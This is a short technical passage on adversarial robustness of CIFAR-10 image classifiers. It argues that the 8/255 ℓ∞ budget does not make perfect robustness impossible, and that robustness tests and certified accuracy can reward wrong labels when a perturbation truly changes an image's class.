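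They also conclude that perfect robustness is impossible at this budget. That holds for a classifier that agrees with people, because it would have to change its answer when the image changes class, but not for every possible classifier. The closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes that Risse and colleagues reported differ by 0.27 in ℓ∞, more than eight times the 8/255 budget. No attack at 8/255 could therefore make them identical, and a classifier that had memorised the right answers could score 100%.

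If an attacker can turn a horse into a recognisable deer with a perturbation of at most 8/255, a network passes the robustness test only by still labelling the image a horse, which is wrong. Certified accuracy has the same problem, since a proof of robustness for the original image would guarantee that wrong label.
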